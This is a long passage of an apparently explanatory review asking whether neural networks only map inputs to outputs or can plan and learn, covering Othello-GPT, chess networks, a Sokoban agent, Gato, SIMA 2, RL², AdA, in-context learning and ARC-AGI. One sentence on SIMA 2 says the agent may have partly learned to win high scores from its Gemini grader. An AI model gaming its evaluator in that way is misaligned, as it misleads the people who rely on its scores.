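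Chollet is partly right about this model. Its rough path resembles interpolation, and its digit sums are memorized facts. But the exact path doesn't blend nearby examples, and the model combines the two paths' results to reach an answer that neither could supply alone. Researchers disagree about how orderly such methods are. Nikankin and others, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a coiled-spring shape, and add them with a version of the clock method. The two descriptions may be compatible, because an angle that completes a full turn every ten numbers is one way to represent a last digit.

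Lindsey and colleagues found intermediate steps outside arithmetic too. The model activated features for Texas and then for Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would not have changed the answer if the model had relied only on a memorized link from Dallas to Austin, although it had such a link as well.

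In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. So although the model produces one word at a time, it can select a line's last word in advance and write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

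These examples are selected successes. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. The interventions are good evidence that the model used these methods in these cases, but they do not show how often it uses them.

### A board inside a network that saw only moves

In Othello, a move places a disc on the board and turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to predict legal moves from such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

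Non-linear probes could estimate the contents of the board from the network's activity with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly. This left some doubt about whether the network or the more powerful non-linear probe was working out the position. The researchers therefore edited the activity to represent a different board, and in some situations the network's predictions changed to suit that board.

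*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt. The earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Linear probes worked with these labels. The researchers could then control the network's moves by adding and subtracting simple patterns. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found very similar board features in all of them.

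The network therefore keeps track of a board and uses it, but how it does so is less clear. Other researchers have argued that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules, each covering a small part of the board, such as three squares in the top row, rather than one general rule for turning discs over. The 2023 study also found hints of several mechanisms for predicting legal moves near the end of the game. Local rules would fit Vafa and colleagues' result that networks could produce boards that contained mistakes but allowed exactly the right legal moves.

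If this is right, Othello-GPT works out the board with a large set of local rules, which falls between the stored answers critics describe and the single general rule a programmer would write. This is still computation, since no list of stored games could cover all the positions that arise. But a set of local rules can have gaps that a general rule would not, and those gaps would appear in positions that were rare in training.

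### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play chess without tree search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, to label positions and moves from 10 million games with their values, which produced 15 billion training values. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict these values.

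The best resulting player reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess, on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved difficult chess puzzles but did not match Stockfish perfectly.

By Ng's criterion, this network only maps inputs to outputs, because it learned from labelled examples and turns a position into values in a single pass. It is hard to explain as a store of answers, since it had about one weight for every 56 training values and chess games constantly reach new positions. The result shows that a fixed function can do much of what people assumed needed search, but not whether the function looks ahead internally or judges positions by their present features.

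Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) addressed this question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, using another network, from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program combines its network with a tree search, but they studied the network alone. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a separate position in its input. Researchers can therefore examine the activity for a particular square. They can also change the board position slightly, run the network again and copy activity from one run into the other to find out which squares affect the choice of move.

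Jenner and colleagues found that the network's activity contains information about its own best move two turns ahead, and that this information influences the move it chooses now. So some look-ahead can happen within a single pass through the layers. Their evidence comes from unusually complicated positions, where looking ahead matters most. They studied one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead in a chess network.

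### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The best evidence for planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The agent is "model-free", which means its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves and no search procedure. It is a recurrent network that passes its activity through the same three layers three times before every move.

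Earlier work had shown that agents of this kind play better if they have extra time before their first move. That looks like planning, but other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues required evidence that the agent forms plans, that it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans affect what it does.

They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers the network held for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given the raw board, so the information about future moves came largely from the network's own computation.

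When the researchers drew the predictions for all the squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box, others grew backwards from a target, and several grew at once. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate, although the board had not changed.

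To test whether the routes guided the agent, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent finished the level by the long route. They repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar size for comparison. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

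| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe's patterns | Agent's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe's patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, so the comparison was necessary. The probe's patterns still did much better in every case. Richens and colleagues' theorem left open whether an agent uses the information it encodes about its environment. These interventions show that this agent uses its predictions to choose its moves.

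Bush and colleagues also examined 50 saved versions of the agent from the first fifth of its training. The better the probes could read the routes in a version, the more that version benefited from extra time to think.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of individual examples in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one. But some of these examples come from levels unlike those in training, such as ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play, and the agent adapted its routes to these changes. With its weights frozen, the network forms a plan for each new level and revises it before acting, although Chollet counts planning among the abilities that separate people from networks.

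### One mapping, several methods

Calling a network a mapping describes what it computes but not how. Even for a task as simple as modular addition, networks can compute the same mapping by different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings was enough to make networks learn a qualitatively different method. Whether a network has stored its answers, learned many local rules or found a general procedure therefore depends on the particular network.

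The method matters to reading 2 because it helps explain where a network will fail. The one-layer addition network failed on long carries because it had no way to pass them along, and training it on more sums of the kind it already got right would not have helped. Reading 3 is harder to test this way. The Sokoban agent makes a new plan for each level, but it learned how to plan during training and plans only for Sokoban. Researchers have explained whole networks only for very small tasks. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

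## Experiments with agents trained across many tasks

The Sokoban agent forms plans, but only in Sokoban. A general agent has to handle many tasks, and experiments with many tasks differ in what the tasks share. In DeepMind's early work, the tasks shared only a learning procedure, which produced a new network for every game. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Generalist Agent* that using one network design for every task is much more common than using one set of weights. Other experiments test whether a network can learn a new task after its weights have been frozen, which would be impossible under reading 3.

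### One learning method, a separate network for each game

DQN learned by correcting its own estimates of the reward to expect after each joystick move, with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. After each move, the program saw the reward r and the new screen. It then calculated a better estimate for the move it had just made:

target = r + γ × (highest estimate for any move on the new screen)

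Here γ is slightly below 1, for example 0.99. If the ball knocks out a brick worth 1 point and the network's highest estimate for a move from the new screen is 10 points, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. Gradient descent then moves the network's estimate for the move just made towards 10.9. Over many updates, a large reward raises the estimates for the moves that lead up to it, so hitting the end of the wall in Breakout can get a high estimate long before the ball breaks through. DQN also stored its past moves and trained on samples of them, and Kumaran and Hassabis report that it did much worse without these stored moves.

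According to Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) in *RL²*, learning this way took nearly 40 days of uninterrupted play per game, compared with two hours for the human player DQN was measured against. They attribute the difference to a lack of prior knowledge, since each network started from scratch.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, applied one learning method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It received the rules but no human games. Its network takes a position, assigns a probability to each move and predicts the result of the game. A tree search uses both outputs to explore possible sequences of moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice and the final result of the game, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero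 won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

AlphaZero's training data did not exist until it played the games, which counts against the critics' claim that training data fix a network's behaviour beforehand. Some of what it learned also seems new to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's chess network for ideas typical of its own games but not of human ones. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these ideas and then did better on similar positions. Four players is a small sample, and practice may account for some of the improvement.

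AlphaZero therefore shows that a learning procedure can produce strategies that nobody put into it. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play Go. The experiment did not test what a trained network can do with a new game.

### One network for hundreds of tasks

Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, write captions for images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same 1.2 billion weights. The team converted text, images, button presses and the positions of robot joints into tokens in one long sequence. Like a language model, Gato is a transformer that predicts the next token. When it plays a game, the software around it carries out the predicted action and adds the next screen to the sequence.

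Gato learned entirely by imitation, so by Ng's criterion this general agent only maps inputs to outputs. Its examples for the simulated tasks came from specialist agents, most of which had learned one task each by reinforcement learning. In most tests, Gato's input began with part of a successful demonstration, which identified the task.

On a scale where random moves score 0% and the expert scores 100%, Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A second network, trained only on Atari, beat the average human in 44 of 51 games. In the other seven, the agents it had imitated also scored below the human average. This fits the critics' view well, because the quality of the examples limited the quality of play.

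The team held out four tasks to test whether training on many tasks helps with a new one. They had hoped to teach Gato a new task by putting demonstrations in its input, but it could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which was too few. Instead, they fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each held-out task and compared it with networks that had different earlier training.

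| Held-out task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on all other data worked best; text and images alone did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Training on all other data worked best, by a small margin; text and images alone made the result worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Training on similar 3D tasks was enough; text and images alone also helped |
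| Boxing on the Atari | No benefit; a network with no earlier training seemed to do best |

The Boxing result is surprising because Gato had trained on dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

Transfer worked much better with a real robot arm. Throughout its robot training, Gato had seen the arm put a red block on a blue one. The team then fine-tuned it on 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, with some simulated examples mixed in. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Skills from the old task clearly carried over, but Gato's weights had to change before it could do the new one, so this is evidence about reading 2, not reading 3.

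*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms and added a repeating cycle. People give 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of a new task, and the agent is fine-tuned on them, then practises the task to produce more data. The next version trains on both the demonstrations and the practice data. The full agent covered 253 tasks.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) extended imitation to more than 1,000 video games. They used online videos that show the player's controller in a corner of the screen, and trained a separate network to read the button presses from the picture. This gave them 40,000 hours of play with the actions labelled. NitroGen takes one frame of the game as input and predicts the next 16 actions. Giving it more frames did not help. The team call their approach "vision-action mapping" and say that NitroGen reacts quickly but cannot plan far ahead.

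Even so, NitroGen did about as well in games that generate a new world each time as in games with fixed layouts, which it might have memorized. To test transfer, the team held out one game at a time from training, then fine-tuned the network on that game and compared it with a network trained only on that game. The earlier training helped mostly with skills that many games share. In a 3D role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings, it raised the success rate by 52% for combat, 25% for finding the way and 5% for tasks specific to the game. These gains are relative, so if the network trained from scratch had succeeded 40% of the time, a 52% gain would raise that to about 61% and a 5% gain would raise it to 42%.

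### Playing unfamiliar games

The agent in *SIMA 2*, by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025), starts from a small version of Google's Gemini language model instead of an untrained network. The team trained it further on recordings of people playing 3D games, then by reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 receives a written instruction and images of the screen. It can write down its reasoning, and it acts by producing text that software turns into key presses and mouse movements. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one.

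The team tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and Minecraft, neither of which it had trained on. The Minecraft tasks included collecting coal and fighting zombies, and SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, which did not have a language model at its core, managed only two. Minecraft was not entirely new to SIMA 2, however, because people have written a great deal about the game online, and the team chose it partly to see whether Gemini's knowledge of it would help.

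Neither the language model nor the training on games would have been enough alone. Without the gameplay training, the small version of Gemini succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the games used for training, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The extra training also made SIMA 2 score lower on standard tests than the model it started from, by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science, in relative terms.

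For comparison, the team recruited people who had experience of video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On a subset of the tasks, these players succeeded about 32% of the time in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft. The team conclude that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching those of a person new to the game, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because people failed mostly by running out of time, while the agent failed mostly by exploring badly.

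The comparison also does not measure the ability described in reading 3. The team counted only people's first attempts, because within two or three tasks players had learned how the game worked and were no longer beginners. SIMA 2's memory holds only a short stretch of recent play, and the experiment did not test whether it improved as quickly as people did.

Instead, the team gave SIMA 2 a way to improve by changing its weights:

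1. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the recording and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The first trial ran the cycle on a fixed list of tasks in the video game ASKA. The original agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, the agent succeeded at all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. Gemini scored the agent in both training and evaluation, so the agent may have learned partly how to get high scores from Gemini. But after practising on tasks proposed by Gemini, the agent also got much further in the game itself and built a shelter within an hour. In a separate trial, practice in computer-generated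 cities improved its performance on most tasks in computer-generated countryside.

This is good evidence that a system can acquire new skills without new human examples. But Reading 3 is about frozen networks, and SIMA 2's weights changed in every round, so a critic could accept the result and say it shows the value of more training.

Researchers also test how well general-purpose models play games without any training on gameplay. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes GameWorld, a test with 170 tasks in 34 games, which pauses the game while the model chooses its next action. Such details matter, and the survey shows that scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games depend heavily on the harness.

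### Learning with frozen weights

As the coin game showed, a fixed function can adapt if its input includes what has happened so far. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gato's authors, compared this input to a computer's working memory and said that language models could hold about 2,000 words at the time. Whether a network uses this memory to learn depends on what it was trained to do.

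In 2016, two groups independently trained networks to learn in this way. Duan and colleagues called their method RL², because it uses reinforcement learning to produce a reinforcement learner. Their recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. On slot machines, training works like this:

1. Create a machine whose arms have random chances of paying out, and clear the hidden state.
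2. Let the network choose an arm, then give it the choice and the reward as part of its next input.
3. Continue for a fixed number of pulls without clearing the hidden state.
4. After many machines, adjust the weights to increase the total reward per machine.

The total covers every pull, so a pull that earns nothing can still be worthwhile if it reveals a better arm. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network does not have to be explicitly programmed to explore, because exploring raises the total. During testing, the weights stay frozen and only the hidden state changes.

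Duan and colleagues' comparison included the slot-machine rule described earlier, which they call "greedy". This rule always pulls the arm with the best record and can miss a better one. They also included the Gittins index, a method from the 1970s that is optimal for a closely related version of the problem. The table gives the average number of wins.

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Greedy rule | Gittins index | RL² |
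|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With only ten pulls, there was little time to benefit from exploring, and the greedy rule did almost as well as anything else. In longer games, RL² clearly beat the greedy rule, so training had produced a function that explores. RL² fell behind the Gittins index with 50 arms and 500 pulls. The same kind of network matched the index when trained to imitate it, so the weakness was in the training method, not in what the network could compute.

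Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used the same idea and emphasized that the learned method can differ from the one that trained it, because it uses patterns in the training tasks. One of their slot machines had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid less than 1 in most games, but the amount showed which arm paid 5, so a payment of 0.2 meant arm 2. Their network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the arm that paid 5. A standard slot-machine method would not use this strategy, because it treats the eleventh arm as just another arm that pays badly.

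Duan and colleagues also put their agent in small mazes with a hidden target and gave it two attempts at each. It saw only what was in front of it. In 1,000 mazes it had not trained on, successful attempts took an average of 52 steps the first time and 39 the second, so the agent was using what it had found out. But it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. It did not improve further when allowed up to five attempts. In larger mazes than any in training, it still found the target more than 95% of the time, but its second route was longer than its first in 29% of mazes, compared with 8% in the small ones.

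These networks meet the test for refuting reading 3 in a limited sense. Their behaviour changes with experience, and their weights could not have contained the route through a new maze, only a way of finding routes.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind built XLand to give agents much more varied tasks than slot machines or mazes. It is a 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects, the other players and the goals, such as "be near the purple sphere" or "put the yellow pyramid next to the black cube". *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Each agent received its goal as part of its input. The final agents earned some reward in nearly all the new generated tasks they were tested on, apart from a few that people could not do either. They also coped with some hand-written games, including versions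 of hide and seek and capture the flag.

Earning some reward is easy, though, and the agents often did it by moving objects around until the goal happened to be satisfied, then stopping. This general strategy is sensible in an unfamiliar world and works on many tasks, but it doesn't require the agent to understand any of them.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, combined XLand with the idea behind RL². *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand with hidden rules. For example, a black cube and a yellow sphere might turn into a new object when they touch, and the agent might need that object to reach its goal. The designers estimate that about 10⁴⁰ tasks are possible. AdA attempts the same task several times. The world resets before each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, and its weights are frozen throughout. A good player uses the early attempts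 to find out which objects combine and the later ones to combine them quickly.

AdA did this on held-out tasks. It trained with up to six attempts per task and kept improving when given more. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved over a few minutes of play, about as quickly as human players did. It did not succeed at every task, and people did better on some of them. Training on a larger and more varied set of tasks made the agent adapt better, as it had in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments.

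AdA is much stronger evidence against reading 3 than the slot machines are, because it had to discover a particular set of hidden rules by trial and error, and a strategy for those rules has several steps. But it had already learned during training that such worlds have hidden rules and that touching objects together reveals them. People start without those billions of steps of practice, although they have a lifetime's experience of objects.

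### Learning from records of learning

RL² and AdA acquired their learning methods through reinforcement learning. Laskin and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that a model can also acquire one by being trained only to predict actions. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded each run in full, from the clumsy first attempts to the skilled last ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. On a new task, with its weights frozen, the transformer started badly and improved as its own attempts accumulated in its input.

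This is because a learner acts differently in the same situation at different stages of learning. To predict the learner's next action, the transformer has to infer from the record what it has learned so far. When the record consists of the transformer's own attempts, the same kind of prediction produces the next step of learning.

In one set of tasks, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room of 9 × 9 squares, where it could see only its own position. The key and the door could each be in any square, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer learned to solve new combinations. When the team left some of the intermediate stages out of the training records, it could do so in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated. Two comparisons support the team's explanation. A transformer trained only on records of experts did not learn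 in this way, because those records contain no improvement to imitate. The input also had to cover several attempts, since a single attempt hardly shows any learning.

Algorithm distillation makes it hard to distinguish mappings from agents. It uses the supervised learning that Ng called narrow, but it produces an agent that improves by trial and error. The agent's policy is still a mapping, as all policies are, so it is more useful to ask how the mapping uses a long history, which depends on the training data.

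A critic can rightly say that the transformer merely copied a learning algorithm, but that still means a frozen network can contain one. The better objection is that the tasks were simple. Finding an invisible goal among 81 squares only requires trying squares and remembering which one gave a reward.

### Do language models learn from examples in their input?

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples, although they were not deliberately trained on learning records. Chollet says that the models only retrieve programs stored during training. One way to test this is to train a network on two rules, "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", then show it that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6 and ask for the output for 4. A network that retrieves the stored rule closest to the examples will multiply by 2 and answer 8, while one that learns the rule from the examples will answer 12.

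Raventós and colleagues ran essentially this test in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023), using rules that had eight numbers instead of one. They varied the number of different rules in training and then tested the transformers on new ones. Transformers trained on few rules answered as if each new rule were one of the old ones. Somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 training rules, the transformers began to fit the new rule directly. The same kind of network can thus either retrieve old rules or learn new ones, depending on how varied its training was.

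This result refutes the general claim that a frozen transformer can only retrieve. It doesn't settle what language models do, because the transformers in the experiment were small and worked only with rules of one mathematical form. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on several families of functions. The networks were very good at recognizing which family the examples came from, but did badly on functions outside those families.

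Some results with real language models favour Chollet. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models examples with wrong answers, chosen at random, and found that accuracy fell only slightly. The models apparently used the examples to identify a familiar task, such as judging whether a review is positive, rather than to learn the task. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found compact patterns of activity that represent tasks such as "give the opposite". Adding such a pattern while the model processed an unrelated input made it carry out the task, which is close to what Chollet describes.

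Other results don't fit simple retrieval. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues consistently reversed the labels on the examples in the prompt, so that positive reviews were marked negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, but large ones gave the reversed labels, contrary to what they had learned in training. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) describes a harder test using Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers that hardly appears online. Given a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences in its input, the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

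Aycock and colleagues (2025) examined that kind of result in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* and found that nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. The model used words it could not have stored, so it had acquired something new, but it seems to have acquired vocabulary and patterns from examples rather than rules it could apply to any sentence.

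In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested several models on artificial tasks with exact rules, such as checking whether a string of symbols has a certain form. More examples improved accuracy, which he counts as learning. But accuracy differed a lot between formally similar tasks and fell when the test questions came from a different distribution than the examples. This suggests that the models often pick up regularities in the examples without finding the underlying rule.

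Chollet's account is thus a fair description of how models handle many everyday prompts, where the task is already familiar, but it is too strong as a general claim. Models can override what they learned in training and use information found only in their input, though they are less reliable at finding a rule than at following a pattern.

### How new the new tasks were

Most of these experiments are limited because their held-out tasks came from the same source as the training tasks. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) states this condition when it describes networks that learn with fixed parameters from "a new task from the same task distribution". RL²'s test machines came from the same generator as its training machines, and AdA's held-out tasks came largely from the XLand generator.

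A huge number of possible tasks does not remove the problem. AdA's world has about 10⁴⁰ tasks, but there are also about 10⁴⁰ ways to choose two 20-digit numbers to add, and one method, adding digit by digit and carrying, solves them all. The number of different methods the tasks require is what matters, and nobody has a good way to count those.

Some of the tests went beyond the training distribution. Duan and colleagues tested their agent in larger mazes, where it still found the targets but reused its knowledge less well. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on slot machines whose good arm usually had an odd number. It still learned to find the good arm on machines where that arm usually had an even number. Both tests kept the task the same and changed either the size of the maze or the odds that a given arm was the good one.

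SIMA 2 and NitroGen were tested on games from other studios, which is more demanding because no single program generated them. But commercial games share many conventions. The SIMA Team note that ASKA, like the games in training, involves gathering resources, using menus and building, and NitroGen gained least on tasks specific to one game. A stricter test would use games with rules that the agent's developers have not seen and that the agent can only discover by playing.

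## Puzzles and games whose rules must be found out: the ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles tasks that neither it nor its developers could prepare for. He published the first in 2019, along with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, that defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge, and one plays a new game well after ten rounds while the other needs ten million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent, even if both end up playing equally well.

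To measure this, a test has to limit what a system can know in advance. In Chollet's test, every puzzle follows a different rule and comes with only a few examples. The puzzles also avoid language and facts about the world. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only knowledge that children have before about age four, such as the idea that objects hold together and can be counted.

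### Coloured grids

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually three, and one unpaired grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the unpaired grid. The solver gets two attempts.

In a simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair might have green lines on a black background, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same, except that the black cells inside the loops are yellow. The test grid is larger and has loops of new shapes, one of them with a gap. A person soon sees that the rule is to fill enclosed areas, and leaves the loop with the gap unfilled. A cruder rule, such as "turn a black cell yellow if there is green to its left and right", might fit all the examples and still fail on the test grid.

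Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first test, ARC-AGI-1, and between them solved every one. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, got about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger did not raise scores much. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, reports that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026.

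### What raised the scores

Progress came from systems that do more work on each puzzle. One method, test-time training, continues to train the network on the puzzle's own examples before the network answers. This raised the best score in the 2024 competition to 53.5%. Because the weights change for every puzzle, that score doesn't measure what a frozen network can do.

Reasoning models can attempt the puzzles with their weights frozen, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to do well this way. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. The length of the reasoning varies widely. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think, a version set to think for longer, used 138,000.

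Developers can also add a refinement loop, which works roughly like this:

1. A language model proposes a rule for the puzzle, as a short program or in ordinary words.
2. The rule is applied to the first grid of each example pair, and the result is compared with the second grid.
3. The model receives the mistakes and proposes a better rule.
4. The loop repeats until the rule gets all the examples right, and the software then applies it to the test grid.

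In the puzzle with the green loops, one example might contain a line with a gap. A rule that coloured every cell between two green ones would fail there, and the model would have to find a rule closer to "colour the enclosed cells". By testing each proposed rule against the examples, the process in effect searches for the right mapping from grid to grid, which no training data had supplied.

The second test, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. People take about 300 seconds on average per puzzle, compared with about 30 on the first test. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, using test-time training and a large supply of artificial puzzles. The best commercial model at the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025). A refinement loop by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the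 cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) listed Anthropic's new model at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC, a small system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with a network of only 76,000 random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone, looking for the most compact description of the examples. It solved 20% of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. That score is modest, but it can't have come from similar puzzles seen in training.

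### Were the results still bounded by knowledge?

The large commercial models may have been trained on similar puzzles. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that these models could reason well only in domains that their training data covered. They thought AI could reliably automate a task if the model knew enough about the domain and something could check its answers. They wrote that people's ability to reason is not tied to their knowledge in this way, and that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still science fiction.

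Part of Chollet and colleagues' evidence came from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. The researchers could not tell whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

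A private set of puzzles doesn't fully protect against this. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. If the invented puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, any new one will be close to one the model has trained on, even if none of the private puzzles was among them, and the model will hardly have to adapt.

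The argument about knowledge is plausible but hard to test. People outside the companies can't see what the training data covers, so whenever a model succeeds, a critic can say the data must have included that domain. To avoid this, a test needs tasks that are new by some independent standard.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the foundation's attempt at such a test. An in-house studio designed its 135 small video games by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The game waits for the player to move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and AI models are told in their prompt only that this is a game and the goal is to win.

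In one of the public games, called cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both facts, notice that a pattern in the top left corner is the target, and work out that turning the container the right way before dipping it reproduces the pattern. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they don't use conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. *Schema* (2026), a paper about an agent that writes programs to describe unknown environments, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games.

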